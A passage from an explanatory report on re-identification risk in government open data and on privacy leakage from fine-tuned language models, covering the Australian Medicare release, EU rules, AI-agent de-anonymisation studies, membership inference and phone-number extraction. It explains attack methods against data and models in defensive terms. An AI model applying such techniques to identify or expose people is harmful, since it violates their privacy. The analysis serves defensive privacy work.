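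- Data can become personal again as techniques improve and more information becomes available, so holders should reassess them from time to time.

Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October as the end of the consultation, so the details may still change. The EDPB also describes an easier case, in which a hospital sends an independent institute extracts from patient records that do not by themselves identify anyone, and the institute decides how to use them. Whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on its own means of identifying the patients. A platform that released data to one vetted laboratory could make a similar argument, but not for a public download.

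### The fight over the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of the court's approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the package would also merge the EU's rules on open data and non-personal data into a single law.

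The Commission proposed that information should not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person, and should not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could. The second part matters more for open data because it might let an agency that had deleted the key linking its records to people publish a file as non-personal, even if it knew that insurers could match the records to customers.

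The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026, pointing to another part of the ruling, where the court held that impersonal data may become personal when someone makes them available to a recipient who has the means to identify people. The National Law Review article, written by a law firm, disagreed with the regulators about the ruling as a whole, which it read as supporting a test based on each recipient. But it conceded that the sentence about later recipients was uncertain enough to threaten people's rights. The regulators have the better argument on that sentence, because publishing makes the data available to people who can identify someone.

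Member states negotiated their own version in the Council of the EU. Their first compromise deleted the new definition, as Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reported. In May 2026 the Council's presidency proposed new provisions on pseudonymisation instead, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Industry was unhappy with these too. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) argued that one of the new articles conflicted with the *SRB* ruling and would hold back Europe's data economy.

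A compromise of 3 September moved partway back towards the Commission's position. Under it, pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual, but the GDPR's general definition of personal data would stay the same (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). That position keeps the existing definition and adds wording to clarify pseudonymisation and when someone is identifiable (The Brussels Times, 2026, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

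None of this is law yet. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes the joint draft that the Parliament's committees published in June. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks between the two institutions can begin once the Parliament has agreed its position. The September wording would probably change little for a platform that publishes to everyone, but it would matter more to an agency that shares coded records with a few chosen developers.

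### The Australian medical claims

The best-documented test of these ideas on a state data platform took place in Australia. On 1 August 2016, the Department of Health published claims data on data.gov.au for a random 10% of people in Medicare, the public health insurance system. The files covered medical services from 1984 to 2014 and subsidised prescriptions from 2003 to 2014. Culnane and colleagues put the number of people at about 2.9 million, while the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), put it at about 2.5 million and the number of lines of data at about 3 billion.

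The files contained no names or addresses, but each patient had a code that linked all their claims, so each person's entry was a medical history up to 30 years long. The OAIC's *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (2018) lists several precautions the department had taken. The table shows the main ones alongside what later emerged.

| Precaution | What later emerged |
|---|---|
| Scrambling the ID numbers of doctors and other providers | Researchers reversed all of them |
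| Scrambling patients' ID numbers | Nobody is known to have reversed them |
| Moving each patient's dates by up to 14 days | More than 55,000 mothers were still unique by the dates they gave birth |
| Removing very rare services | Combinations of common events still singled people out |
| Publishing only a tenth of the population | Other public figures could sometimes confirm a match |

The provider numbers were decrypted first. On 8 September, three University of Melbourne researchers told the national statistics bureau that they could recover them, and the department took the files down the same day. The researchers' original reports became public only in July 2026, when the department released them under the freedom of information law. The first, *Deanonymizing the Medicare Benefits Schedule (MBS) and Pharmaceutical Benefits Schedule (PBS) dataset* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2016),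 states that the researchers had decrypted every provider number using only public information. They had not decrypted any patient numbers, but the online documentation led them to suspect that the department had scrambled those the same way.

The department blacked out the method in both documents. The general weakness has been public since 2018, when the OAIC explained that the department had used a home-made scheme instead of a recognised encryption algorithm. Still, there is an argument for withholding the details, because people downloaded the dataset about 1,500 times in its month online and those copies remained after it was withdrawn. The department could easily have avoided the flaw by giving each provider a random number with no mathematical link to the real one.

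The researchers praised the department for describing its method on the website, because that allowed them to find the fault, and recommended that agencies publish such methods long before the data. They later learned that people on Twitter had been discussing the same weakness weeks before the researchers reported it. If the department had published only the description in July, it might have heard of the problem before releasing any records.

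### Finding patients from known facts

In the next attack, Culnane and colleagues used only the unencrypted parts of the records, comparing them with public facts about people, so better encryption would not have protected the patients.

Teague first searched the dataset for herself. It had 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Of these, 59 had children born in the same years as two of hers, and 23 of those women were in her state. None matched the children's exact birthdays, even allowing for the shifted dates, so she was not in the sample. If she had been, the kind of facts found on a typical personal Wikipedia page would have been enough to isolate her.

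The team then looked up well-known people, including mothers, footballers with reported injuries and politicians whose operations had been in the news. They made 43 searches and found 7 unique matches (16%). The sample covered a tenth of the population, so even with perfect information they would have found about four or five genuine matches on average. They estimated that three or four of the seven were correct.

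That estimate shows both how well the method worked and how uncertain it was. For four matches that relied on a single operation, the researchers calculated that the chance of a mistake was at most 50% for one and at most 67% to 90% for the others, although they thought the true chances were lower. Another match turned out to be false. They had found a man of the right age who had taken a test for a rare disease, and they were fairly confident until other figures showed that four men in the same state and age range had taken it around then.

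Those other figures came from a separate dataset in the government's own open data, which gave monthly totals for each medical service by state and ten-year age group, covering the whole population. The total was one in 27% of its entries. When a service happened only once in a state that month, and not at all in the months on either side, a matching record in the sample had to belong to the patient who received it. Culnane and colleagues found 4,919 such records. Anyone who knew that one of these patients had received the treatment could have been certain which record was theirs.

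Each dataset looked safer alone than the two together. A platform with thousands of datasets can't check every pair, and it has no control over what other agencies or companies hold. Private health insurers, for example, know much of what their customers have claimed. Of 2.1 million patients with records in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a yearly total of medical benefits that was unique in the sample. Almost everyone had a unique combination of totals across several years. An insurer could have matched its past customers in bulk, and the patients would probably never have found out.

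The count of 55,000 unique mothers is probably too low. Culnane and colleagues treated two women as indistinguishable if their children's birth dates were within four weeks of each other. But according to the OAIC, the department shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount. This kept the exact number of days between a woman's births, which would distinguish many of the women the researchers treated as indistinguishable.

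### Why the regulator cleared part of the release

The OAIC reported in March 2018 that providers were "reasonably identifiable", the test in Australian privacy law, and that the department had unlawfully disclosed their personal information. It also found that the department had breached its duties to have proper procedures and to protect personal information. The department could not produce a formal decision to publish, and it had not sought outside advice on its encryption for this release. The case closed when the department gave a binding undertaking to improve.

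The OAIC reached the opposite conclusion about patients, finding that the files did not contain their personal information. It judged the risk to any given patient "extremely low" because an attacker would need to know something unusual about the patient or know their medical history very fully, and even then could hardly confirm that a match was correct. It accepted in a footnote that the researchers had probably re-identified a few people.

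The Melbourne team did not accept this. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) describes how they again re-identified people, this time in data released by the state of Victoria. They called the Victorian release a predictable consequence of the federal government's refusal to deal with the first one. They argued that officials who are told patients were not identifiable have little reason to change how they publish data.

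Both sides can be right about the facts, because the risk varied between patients. In 2016 it was low for a typical patient, since few people had both the skill and the information to identify them, but much higher for a footballer whose knee operation had been widely reported. Australia's regulator gave weight to the low risk to any given patient, while the EDPB's draft would require the risk to be insignificant for everyone in the dataset. The files would very likely have failed the EDPB's test.

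The OAIC was also more cautious in its advice than in its legal finding. It doubted whether anyone could de-identify such a large and detailed set of individual records well enough for open release while keeping it useful. Culnane and colleagues make a similar argument.

The government also responded with a bill to make re-identifying published data a crime, but Parliament did not pass it. The bill might have deterred some attackers, but it would also have threatened researchers who report faults. Culnane and colleagues add that an insurer could have avoided the offence by matching the files against a de-identified copy of its own records, then linking the results to its customers.

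### What AI agents have changed

When the department assessed its release, it assumed that anyone trying to identify patients would be competent and motivated but have no specialist skills. It thought people with decryption expertise were very unlikely to try. Finding patients took roughly the skills of an undergraduate computing degree, and hours of reading news stories and turning them into searches. AI agents, language models that can search the web and carry out a series of steps, now supply much of that skill and labour.

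In January 2026, Li used widely available models with web search on published interviews with scientists, from which the publisher had removed identifying details. The models linked 6 of 24 interviews to specific published work, which in some cases was enough to identify the person. In February, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues matched pseudonymous online profiles to one another and to named accounts. At best, their system found 68% of the people, with 90% of its matches correct. The best older method found almost nobody at that level of accuracy.

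The third study, by Ko and colleagues in March, uses the data most like a government table. Netflix released film ratings without names, and researchers showed in 2008 that they could identify some users by comparing the ratings with public reviews on another site. Ko and colleagues gave AI agents a version of the same problem. The agents recovered 79.2% of identities in the sparsest setting, while an older method recovered 56.0%.

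These results apply most directly to the text on state data platforms, such as interviews, complaints and call transcripts, because prose contains odd details that a model can look up. Developers also need text and speech to fine-tune language models, so the datasets most in demand for local models are among the most exposed. A web search would identify fewer farmers in Bihar than scientists with publication lists, because the farmers leave fewer traces online. The greater danger to a farmer may be someone who knows the area, such as a moneylender with a list of borrowers.

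There is less evidence for tables of codes and dates. Netflix ratings resemble medical claims in that both are long lists of individually ordinary events. But the Netflix test starts with information about each person that matches the records, and for most patients no such information is public. Where it is public, agents could take over the slowest part of the Australian searches, in which people had to read articles about 43 individuals, and do it for thousands.

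Agents can still produce false matches. Suppose a system finds 68% of the people who are in a dataset and wrongly matches 7.6% of everyone it looks for. If everyone it looks for is in the dataset, about 90% of its matches are right. If only one in ten is, as in the Australian sample, a search for 1,000 people gives 68 correct matches and 76 false ones. Those matches would be too unreliable for an attacker who wants proof, but might be good enough for one who only wants to send scam messages. A person wrongly linked to an HIV prescription could also suffer.

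Easier searches also weaken the legal case for publication. European law treats an attack as unlikely if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, and the OAIC cleared the patient records partly because the steps were so extensive. Both judgements depend on how much effort the work takes at the time. The EDPB tells publishers to allow for reasonably foreseeable technology as well, so an assessment from before 2026 that relied on the effort involved probably needs redoing.

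### What the remedies cost

Blurring the records is the simplest remedy and has the clearest measurements. Culnane and colleagues calculated how many mothers would have remained unique if the department had moved the dates further.

| Largest shift in dates | Mothers still unique by childbirth dates |
|---|---|
| 14 days, as published | More than 55,000 |
| 28 days | 30,000 |
| 90 days | More than 9,000 |

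A 90-day shift protects about five in six of the women who were exposed, so the researchers seem too harsh in calling this a small gain. But it leaves thousands unprotected and moves some events by a whole trimester, which would make a study of which medicines are safe in early pregnancy useless. Removing unusual patients also biases the data, and patients with ordinary lives still have unique combinations of events.

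A related rule, k-anonymity, requires every combination of chosen details to fit at least k people. With k set at 10, a publisher would merge postcodes or age groups until no cell had fewer than ten people. The publisher must guess which details an attacker might know, and with 30 years of claims almost any detail could be one of them. The rule can also fail even if nobody can be singled out. If all ten men in a cell have the same illness, anyone who knows a man is in the cell learns his diagnosis.

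**Aggregation** goes further by publishing totals and no individual records. Totals are exact and often sufficient for planning clinics or tracking disease, but they are not automatically anonymous. More than a quarter of Australia's monthly totals described a single patient. Two harmless totals can also reveal a third by subtraction. If a village reports 40 patients with tuberculosis, and a second table that leaves out one household reports 39, readers can tell that someone in that household has tuberculosis. Hiding small totals helps, but the publisher has to check that readers cannot calculate them from the others. Totals are nearly useless for fine-tuning a language model, which needs sentences.

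Differential privacy deals with subtraction by adding random noise to every published result. Its promise is that the results will look almost the same whether or not any one person is in the data:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one person, M is the program that produces the results, and S is any set of possible results. The publisher chooses ε. At ε = 0.1, adding one person can make any result at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, so the guarantee is weaker. For any ε, the guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, including datasets not yet published. None of the other methods that alter data can offer this.

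A smaller ε makes the published statistics less accurate. For a simple count of people, the standard method adds noise that averages 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 the published count is off by 10 on average, which is 3% of a cell of 350 people but twice a count of five. The error also grows with the number of tables. A publisher that wants a total ε of 1 across 100 tables might give each one 0.01, making the average error 100, or 29% of a cell of 350. Statistics would be much less accurate for small villages than for big cities. If the tables count bills instead of people, protecting a patient with 500 bills takes 500 times the noise, unless the publisher limits how many bills it counts per person.

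Synthetic data keep the form of individual records. A program learns the patterns in the real data and generates records of artificial people that follow them, so developers can test software or train models without handling real records. The main drawback is that the synthetic data lack any pattern the program failed to learn. For example, women over 48 in one region might respond badly to a drug. If the real data include only three of them, the program may leave the pattern out. If it reproduces the pattern faithfully, it may copy the three women's histories, because a model can leak its training data. Combining synthetic data with differential privacy limits the copying but reintroduces noise. An artificial Konkani complaint may also lack the spelling, dialect and mixing of languages that made the real one worth collecting.

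Controlled access leaves the data accurate and restricts who can use them. From 2005 Australia supplied a sample of prescription records to approved researchers, without any known incident. Each researcher had to explain the project, get a committee's approval, and follow rules on storing and destroying the data. Fewer than 20 clients had access in 2016. The department de-identified the 2016 public release in a similar way and relied on a review of the older, restricted release. The OAIC held that it should have assessed the risk again, because a technique that is adequate for 20 supervised researchers can fail when anyone can access the data.

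| Remedy | Cost in accuracy | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting dates and merging categories | Grows with the blurring, and may ruin studies that depend on timing | Long histories stay unique |
| Aggregation | None in the totals, but individual records and text are lost | Small totals, and subtraction between tables |
| Differential privacy | Small for large groups, severe for small groups or many tables | Limited by ε, if the publisher sets it low enough |
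| Synthetic data | Rare patterns and natural language suffer most | Copied records, unless the generator has its own protection |
| Controlled access | None | Misuse or theft by someone with access |

Controlled access works best for detailed records and free text, where the other methods either remove what is useful or leave people identifiable. It takes time and excludes many developers, including the small firms that a platform like AIKosh is supposed to help. AIKosh's restricted setting controls access only partly, because an approved developer still gets a full copy on their own computer. A stronger version would keep the files on the platform's servers and let approved developers train there, taking away only the finished model.

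A platform could also test a dataset before deciding how open to make it. For the farmers' questions, it could set aside the real names and addresses, give the de-identified text to a hired team with AI agents, and count how many farmers the team identifies. The team should include people from the district, who know things that are not on the web. If the team finds even a few farmers, the platform could publish totals by crop and region, and share the questions themselves only with developers it has approved.

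## What a model fine-tuned on traceable data reveals

A platform may label a dataset non-personal even though a neighbour, or an AI agent searching the web, could recognise people in it. Regardless of the label, fine-tuning on a call transcript makes the model more likely to produce the text in it, including a farmer's phone number. But a developer who relies on the label may see no reason to mask the number, shorten the training or restrict who can download the finished model.

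The main danger is memorisation, in which a model retains specific training examples, so that someone can recover them or detect that they were used. A model can also harm people whose data it has not memorised.

### Four effects on a person

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a farm-advice model on 20,000 helpline transcripts. One caller, Ramesh, grows cotton in a small village and mentions a debt to a moneylender.

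| Effect | Example | Must Ramesh's transcript be in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a record | Given the start of his transcript, the model continues it with his phone number | Yes, unless the model guesses the number |
| Revealing membership | Someone with a copy of the transcript tests the model and learns that the developer trained on it | Yes |
| Inferring an attribute | Given his village, age and crop, the model says he is probably in debt | No |
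| Making a false statement | Asked about him by name, the model describes a bank loan he never took out | No |

Even when an attacker already has someone's transcript, confirming that it was in the training data can harm that person, depending on who else is in the dataset. *LEAK IT* (Maricato, 2026) gives the example of a model trained only on patients with one disease, where showing that someone's record was used reveals the diagnosis. A model trained on transcripts from a helpline for farmers applying for debt relief would create the same problem.

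### Why fine-tuning increases memorisation

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, using most of it only once or a few times. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and developers often go through them several times. In a dataset of 2,000 transcripts, each transcript makes up 0.05% of the training examples, a hundred times its share in a dataset of 200,000.

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on student essays, fictitious job applications and medical cases. The models memorised more when the dataset was smaller, when training went on longer and when each example changed the weights more.

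The usual precaution is early stopping, which means ending training once the model stops improving on examples held back for testing. This prevented much of the memorisation but worked worst for rare details. In one experiment, the answer in 20 of 2,000 examples was an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. The other 1,980 taught an ordinary skill. The model kept improving at that skill for several passes, and each pass repeated the 20 numbers. By the time early stopping ended the training, the model had memorised them almost perfectly.

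Like those favourite numbers, phone numbers in helpline transcripts can't be predicted from the rest of the conversation, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them. Its average score on held-back transcripts does not reveal this memorisation.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The simplest version uses the loss, which is usually lower for text the model has trained on. But the loss also depends on how ordinary the text is, as these invented figures illustrate.

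| Transcript | In the training data? | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a rare crop | Yes | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Question about rainfall | Yes | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Question about a rare pest | No | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Question about seed prices | No | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

These are average losses per word fragment. An attacker who flags every transcript with a final loss below 1.2 correctly flags the rainfall question but misses the rare crop and wrongly flags the seed prices. Flagging every transcript whose loss fell by more than 0.5 during fine-tuning classifies all four correctly. To measure the fall, the attacker needs the model from before fine-tuning, which anyone can download if it is open.

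Real records overlap more than this, so researchers look for sharper signals. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use only the positions where the fine-tuned model's first guess is wrong. Where the guess is right, the original model was usually confident too, so training changed little. Where it is wrong, training on the text will still have made the correct word more likely. Their score is:

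EZ = P / N

P is the sum of the increases in the correct words' log-probabilities at those positions, compared with the original model, and N is the sum of the decreases. If the increases total 12 and the decreases 4, the score is 3. A high score suggests that the text was in the training data.

Ilić and colleagues tested this method on GPT-2, a small older model, after fine-tuning it on news articles. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unseen texts by mistake, the score identified 82.6% of the training texts, compared with 5.5% for the loss alone. Training for only one pass would not have prevented detection, since in a larger version of GPT-2 the method identified 54.1% of the training texts after the first pass and 90.2% after the third.

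*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which doesn't need the original model. It puts related examples in the prompt and measures how much they improve the model's predictions. Predictions of text from the training data have little room to improve. On a set of medical conversations, the method ranked a training example above an unseen one about 94% of the time. Both methods need the probability the model gives each word fragment, which some online services don't provide.

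### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

To save computing power, developers often train only a small set of extra weights, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA replaces a layer's table of weights, W, with W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many.

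With so few weights to adjust, the model has less capacity to store individual records. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models both ways on the same news articles. They then measured how many training texts their method could find while again wrongly flagging 1% of unseen texts.

| Model | Weights | Found after full fine-tuning | Found after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 82.6% | 1.5% |
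| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Random guessing would find 1%, so LoRA almost completely hid the training texts of the smallest model. It protected those of the largest model less, and the protection also depended on the data. On a different collection of news, the method found 46.7% of the texts used to train Llama-2 with LoRA. Ilić and colleagues tested only one LoRA setting, and training more extra weights might reduce the protection.

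### Recovering phone numbers

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) reports the clearest experiment on the subject, in which attackers could recover phone numbers from models fine-tuned with LoRA. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. The dataset mixed 14,500 general emails with 2,000 that contained a phone number, some of which they repeated up to five times. They then gave each model the text before a number and checked whether its most likely continuation contained the right digits.

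The table shows the share of numbers recovered, by how often the email appeared in the training data.

| Model | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

An attacker would not know which numbers were correct, but the models' own probabilities were a good guide. The models gave a correct number a higher probability than an incorrect one about 91% of the time, so an attacker could call only the numbers with the highest probabilities.

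The attacker also needs the text before the number. A former helpline employee might have it, as might anyone who received a copy of the transcript with the number blacked out.

The risk from a single appearance is uncertain. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, but their model reproduced very little of the contact information that appeared in only one or two examples. It reproduced 16.4% of the email addresses and phone numbers that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Other models differed widely, with Gemma-2-2B reproducing 88.1% at ten appearances and Gemma-3-1B almost none.

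The Enron emails may explain part of the gap. They have been public for years, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that The Pile, a widely used training collection, contains a version of them. Llama and Qwen may therefore have been trained on some of the numbers before the experiment. The two teams also used different prompts and training settings. The 33.5% figure is better read as a warning about what can happen than as a typical rate.

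### Memorising and guessing

A model sometimes produces the right answer without having memorised it. Given the name Maria Rossi and the start of an email address, almost anyone could guess "maria.rossi". In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that such clues explain most of the leaks reported in earlier research.

They measured how much of the answer the prompt already gives away:

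c = length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer / length of the answer

The overlap between the prompt and the answer, c, is 0.86 if the answer is 555-0142 and the prompt contains the fax number 555-0143, because the two share six of seven digits. Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, giving each model the text that came before an email address or phone number in its training data. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average c was 0.90 for the addresses it completed and 0.50 for the rest. Among cases with c below about 0.5, recovery fell almost to zero in every language. Tests of whether a given text was in the training data did little better than chance.

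This is good evidence that earlier studies overestimated the leakage from initial training. But Luo and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models, and they note that fine-tuning can introduce its own risks.

Maricato's later results are less reassuring, although they too concern initial training. He chose 500 documents from The Pile that contained an email address or phone number and sampled 32 continuations for each from Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on that collection. For 83 documents (16.6%), the model reproduced the exact address or number and did not produce it when given unrelated text. The rate was 35.8% for code and similar files and 12.1% for ordinary prose. The comparison with unrelated text rules out addresses that the model produces whatever text it is given. But the model could still have guessed an address from clues in the correct text, such as a matching name, so the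 comparison only partly answers Luo and colleagues.

The strongest reply is a smaller experiment by Noor and colleagues, who fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 pieces of contact information, repeated different numbers of times. The model reproduced none of them after one appearance, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after 50. The prompts held the same clues each time, so only the additional training can explain the increase. Fine-tuned models do memorise contact details, at least when the details recur, as a regular caller's number would in a helpline dataset.

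### What a model infers about patients

A correct inference about someone's health is weaker evidence of memorisation than a correct phone number, because a good medical model should infer illnesses from symptoms. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) presents six tests to separate this ability from memorisation and applies them to a model trained on de-identified hospital records. These records consist of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results.

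One test gave the model part of a patient's record, with all codes directly related to a sensitive condition removed. The model generated many possible continuations, and the test flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them. The test flagged nobody when the model received only a patient's age. The next table shows the results when the model received the first 50 codes.

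| Type of condition | Patients flagged | Share of flagged patients who had it | Share of all affected patients found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

Many correct predictions had an ordinary medical explanation. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. Other correct predictions were more suspicious. For a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a short emergency visit, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations.

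Tonekaboni and colleagues tested the suspicious cases by changing the patient's age and running the model again. A prediction memorised from one person should disappear at other ages. In the two cases they describe in detail, the prediction persisted at similar ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern. A membership test also found no significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data.

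The age test could miss some memorisation. If a patient's other codes are unique, the model might recognise the record from those alone and repeat the diagnosis whatever age it is given. Comparing the model with one trained without that patient would be more conclusive, though it requires a second round of training.

Whether the model memorised a patient's alcohol abuse or inferred it from statistics may matter less to the patient than to researchers. An insurer that trusts the model's guess can raise the premium in either case. Leaving one patient's record out of the training data would prevent the model from memorising it, but the model could still make the same inference from other patients' records.

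### False statements about real people

A model that hasn't memorized a phone number often generates a made-up one in the right format. To avoid counting made-up data as leaks, *On the Privacy of LLMs* checks each model's output against 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers known to be in the training data.

An invented phone number can cause harm even though it doesn't leak training data, because it may belong to a stranger, who then gets calls meant for somebody else. In the Enron experiment, Llama failed to give the right number for two-thirds of the emails it had seen once. Errors about debts or diagnoses could do more harm. A model trained on transcripts from Ramesh's village might attribute a neighbour's unpaid loan to him, and a lender could not easily tell that the model had mixed them up.

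### Whether the language matters

Most of this research uses English, but local models often serve other languages. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) fine-tuned small models on 10,000 medical sentences in English, Spanish, French or Italian. They then gave each model the first few words of its training sentences and counted the distinct passages it reproduced.

With five-word prompts, the English model reproduced fewer than 1,000 passages, the French about 1,200, the Spanish more than 6,000 and the Italian more than 8,000. Longer prompts raised the Italian count above 13,000. Membership inference, by contrast, worked best in English, where it was right 59% of the time, and did no better than chance in French.

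Mishra and colleagues attribute the differences to grammar and repetition in each language. That is possible, but each language also had its own starting model, with different earlier training and a different way of splitting words into fragments. Four languages are too few to separate these causes. The results do show that a developer cannot assume a privacy test in English applies to Konkani or Bodo. Smaller languages also tend to have smaller datasets, and experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that this alone would increase memorisation.

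### Removing duplicates

Repetition increases memorisation, so removing duplicates should help. If Al Sahili and colleagues had kept one copy of each email they repeated five times, recovery would probably have fallen from about 94% to 45% for Qwen and from 74% to 34% for Llama. That is a large reduction for a simple step, but many numbers would still be exposed.

Maricato found no benefit from removing near-duplicate documents from the training data of models that had only been pretrained. A Pythia model trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile leaked contact details from 14.0% of the test documents, compared with 12.8% for a model trained on the ordinary version, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was too small to detect a modest improvement. Deduplication also shrank the dataset, so the model went through it about one and a half times, which may have offset some of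 the benefit.

In helpline data, a farmer who calls five times leaves five different transcripts with the same number in each. A program that looks for duplicate documents keeps all five, so searching for repeated numbers and masking them would work better.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy can protect training as well as published statistics. For each batch of B examples, the training program calculates gᵢ, the adjustment to the weights that example i calls for. It then limits the size of each adjustment and adds random noise:

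g = (1/B) × [Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Here ‖gᵢ‖ is the size of the adjustment and C is the maximum allowed. If C is 1, an unusual transcript that would produce an adjustment of size 5 has only a fifth of its normal effect. The noise then helps hide whether that transcript was in the batch.

Noor and colleagues trained four models this way with ε = 5 and recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts, even for contact details that appeared 50 times. Limiting the adjustments without adding noise delayed the leaks in some models, but in Gemma-3-1B it raised the recovery rate for details that appeared 50 times from 61.7% to 83.3%.

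Private training made the models much less accurate. The table compares it with ordinary training on two tasks, sorting news by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | News topics, ordinary | News topics, private | Sentence task, ordinary | Sentence task, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
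| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The sentence task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma's 32.4% is no better than guessing. Larger models might lose less, but Noor and colleagues did not test any.

The formal guarantee is also too weak to rule out recoveries by better attacks than the ones Noor and colleagues tried, which recovered nothing. At ε = 5, including one example in the training data can make a given result up to about 148 times as likely. The guarantee covers a single example, so for a farmer with five transcripts ε rises to 25, at which point the guarantee is almost meaningless.

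Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a more selective method. They train a reference model on half of the data and the main model on the other half, penalising the main model during training wherever it gives a word fragment a much higher probability than the reference model does. If the main model gives a digit a probability of 60% and the reference model gives it 10%, the main model has probably memorised the digit from a single record. The method does not penalise words that both models predict well.

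In their tests, this removed most of the memorisation with little loss of accuracy, while differential privacy erased most of the models' gains from fine-tuning. But the method has no formal guarantee, and nobody has tested it against an attacker who adapts to it. The finished model also learns from only half the data, which is a serious drawback for a language with a few thousand examples.

### Filtering outputs

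A filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it. Maricato considers filters promising for contact details because a leaked number matches the original exactly, so a program can compare each answer with a list of known numbers. Changing how randomly the model chooses its words, another common control, made little difference to the leaks.

The filter's list is itself sensitive data that the developer has to protect. A simple filter might miss a number written out in words or split across two answers. It would also let through a debt the model invented, since no list contains it. Above all, a filter works only while the developer runs the service. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

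### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records. For example, a developer might train the model to give the withdrawn transcripts a lower probability. Unlearning is most appealing for very large models, which are expensive to retrain.

It is hard to show that unlearning worked. Researchers evaluate it with membership inference, as Lu and colleagues mention, so the result depends on how good the inference method is. Suppose a developer tries to remove 200 transcripts from a Llama-2 model trained with LoRA, and the detection rates match those in the news experiment. The stronger test by Ilić and colleagues would flag about 35 of the 200 before unlearning and 2 after perfect unlearning. A test based on the loss alone would flag about 4 before and 2 after, a difference so small that a developer who removed nothing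 could still appear to have succeeded.

For most local models, retraining without the withdrawn records is simpler and more certain. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned and evaluated each of their main configurations, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, in less than an hour on one high-end graphics processor.

### When the platform withdraws the dataset

If a journalist identifies several callers in the helpline transcripts and the ministry withdraws the dataset, training records can help the platform find the models already trained on it. But the developers must then decide whether they can keep using those models.

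In Europe, this depends partly on whether the model counts as anonymous. The EDPB (2024) said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and told regulators to judge each case separately. A model is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about the people whose data went into it and that its answers would reveal such data, even by accident. The assessment must take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

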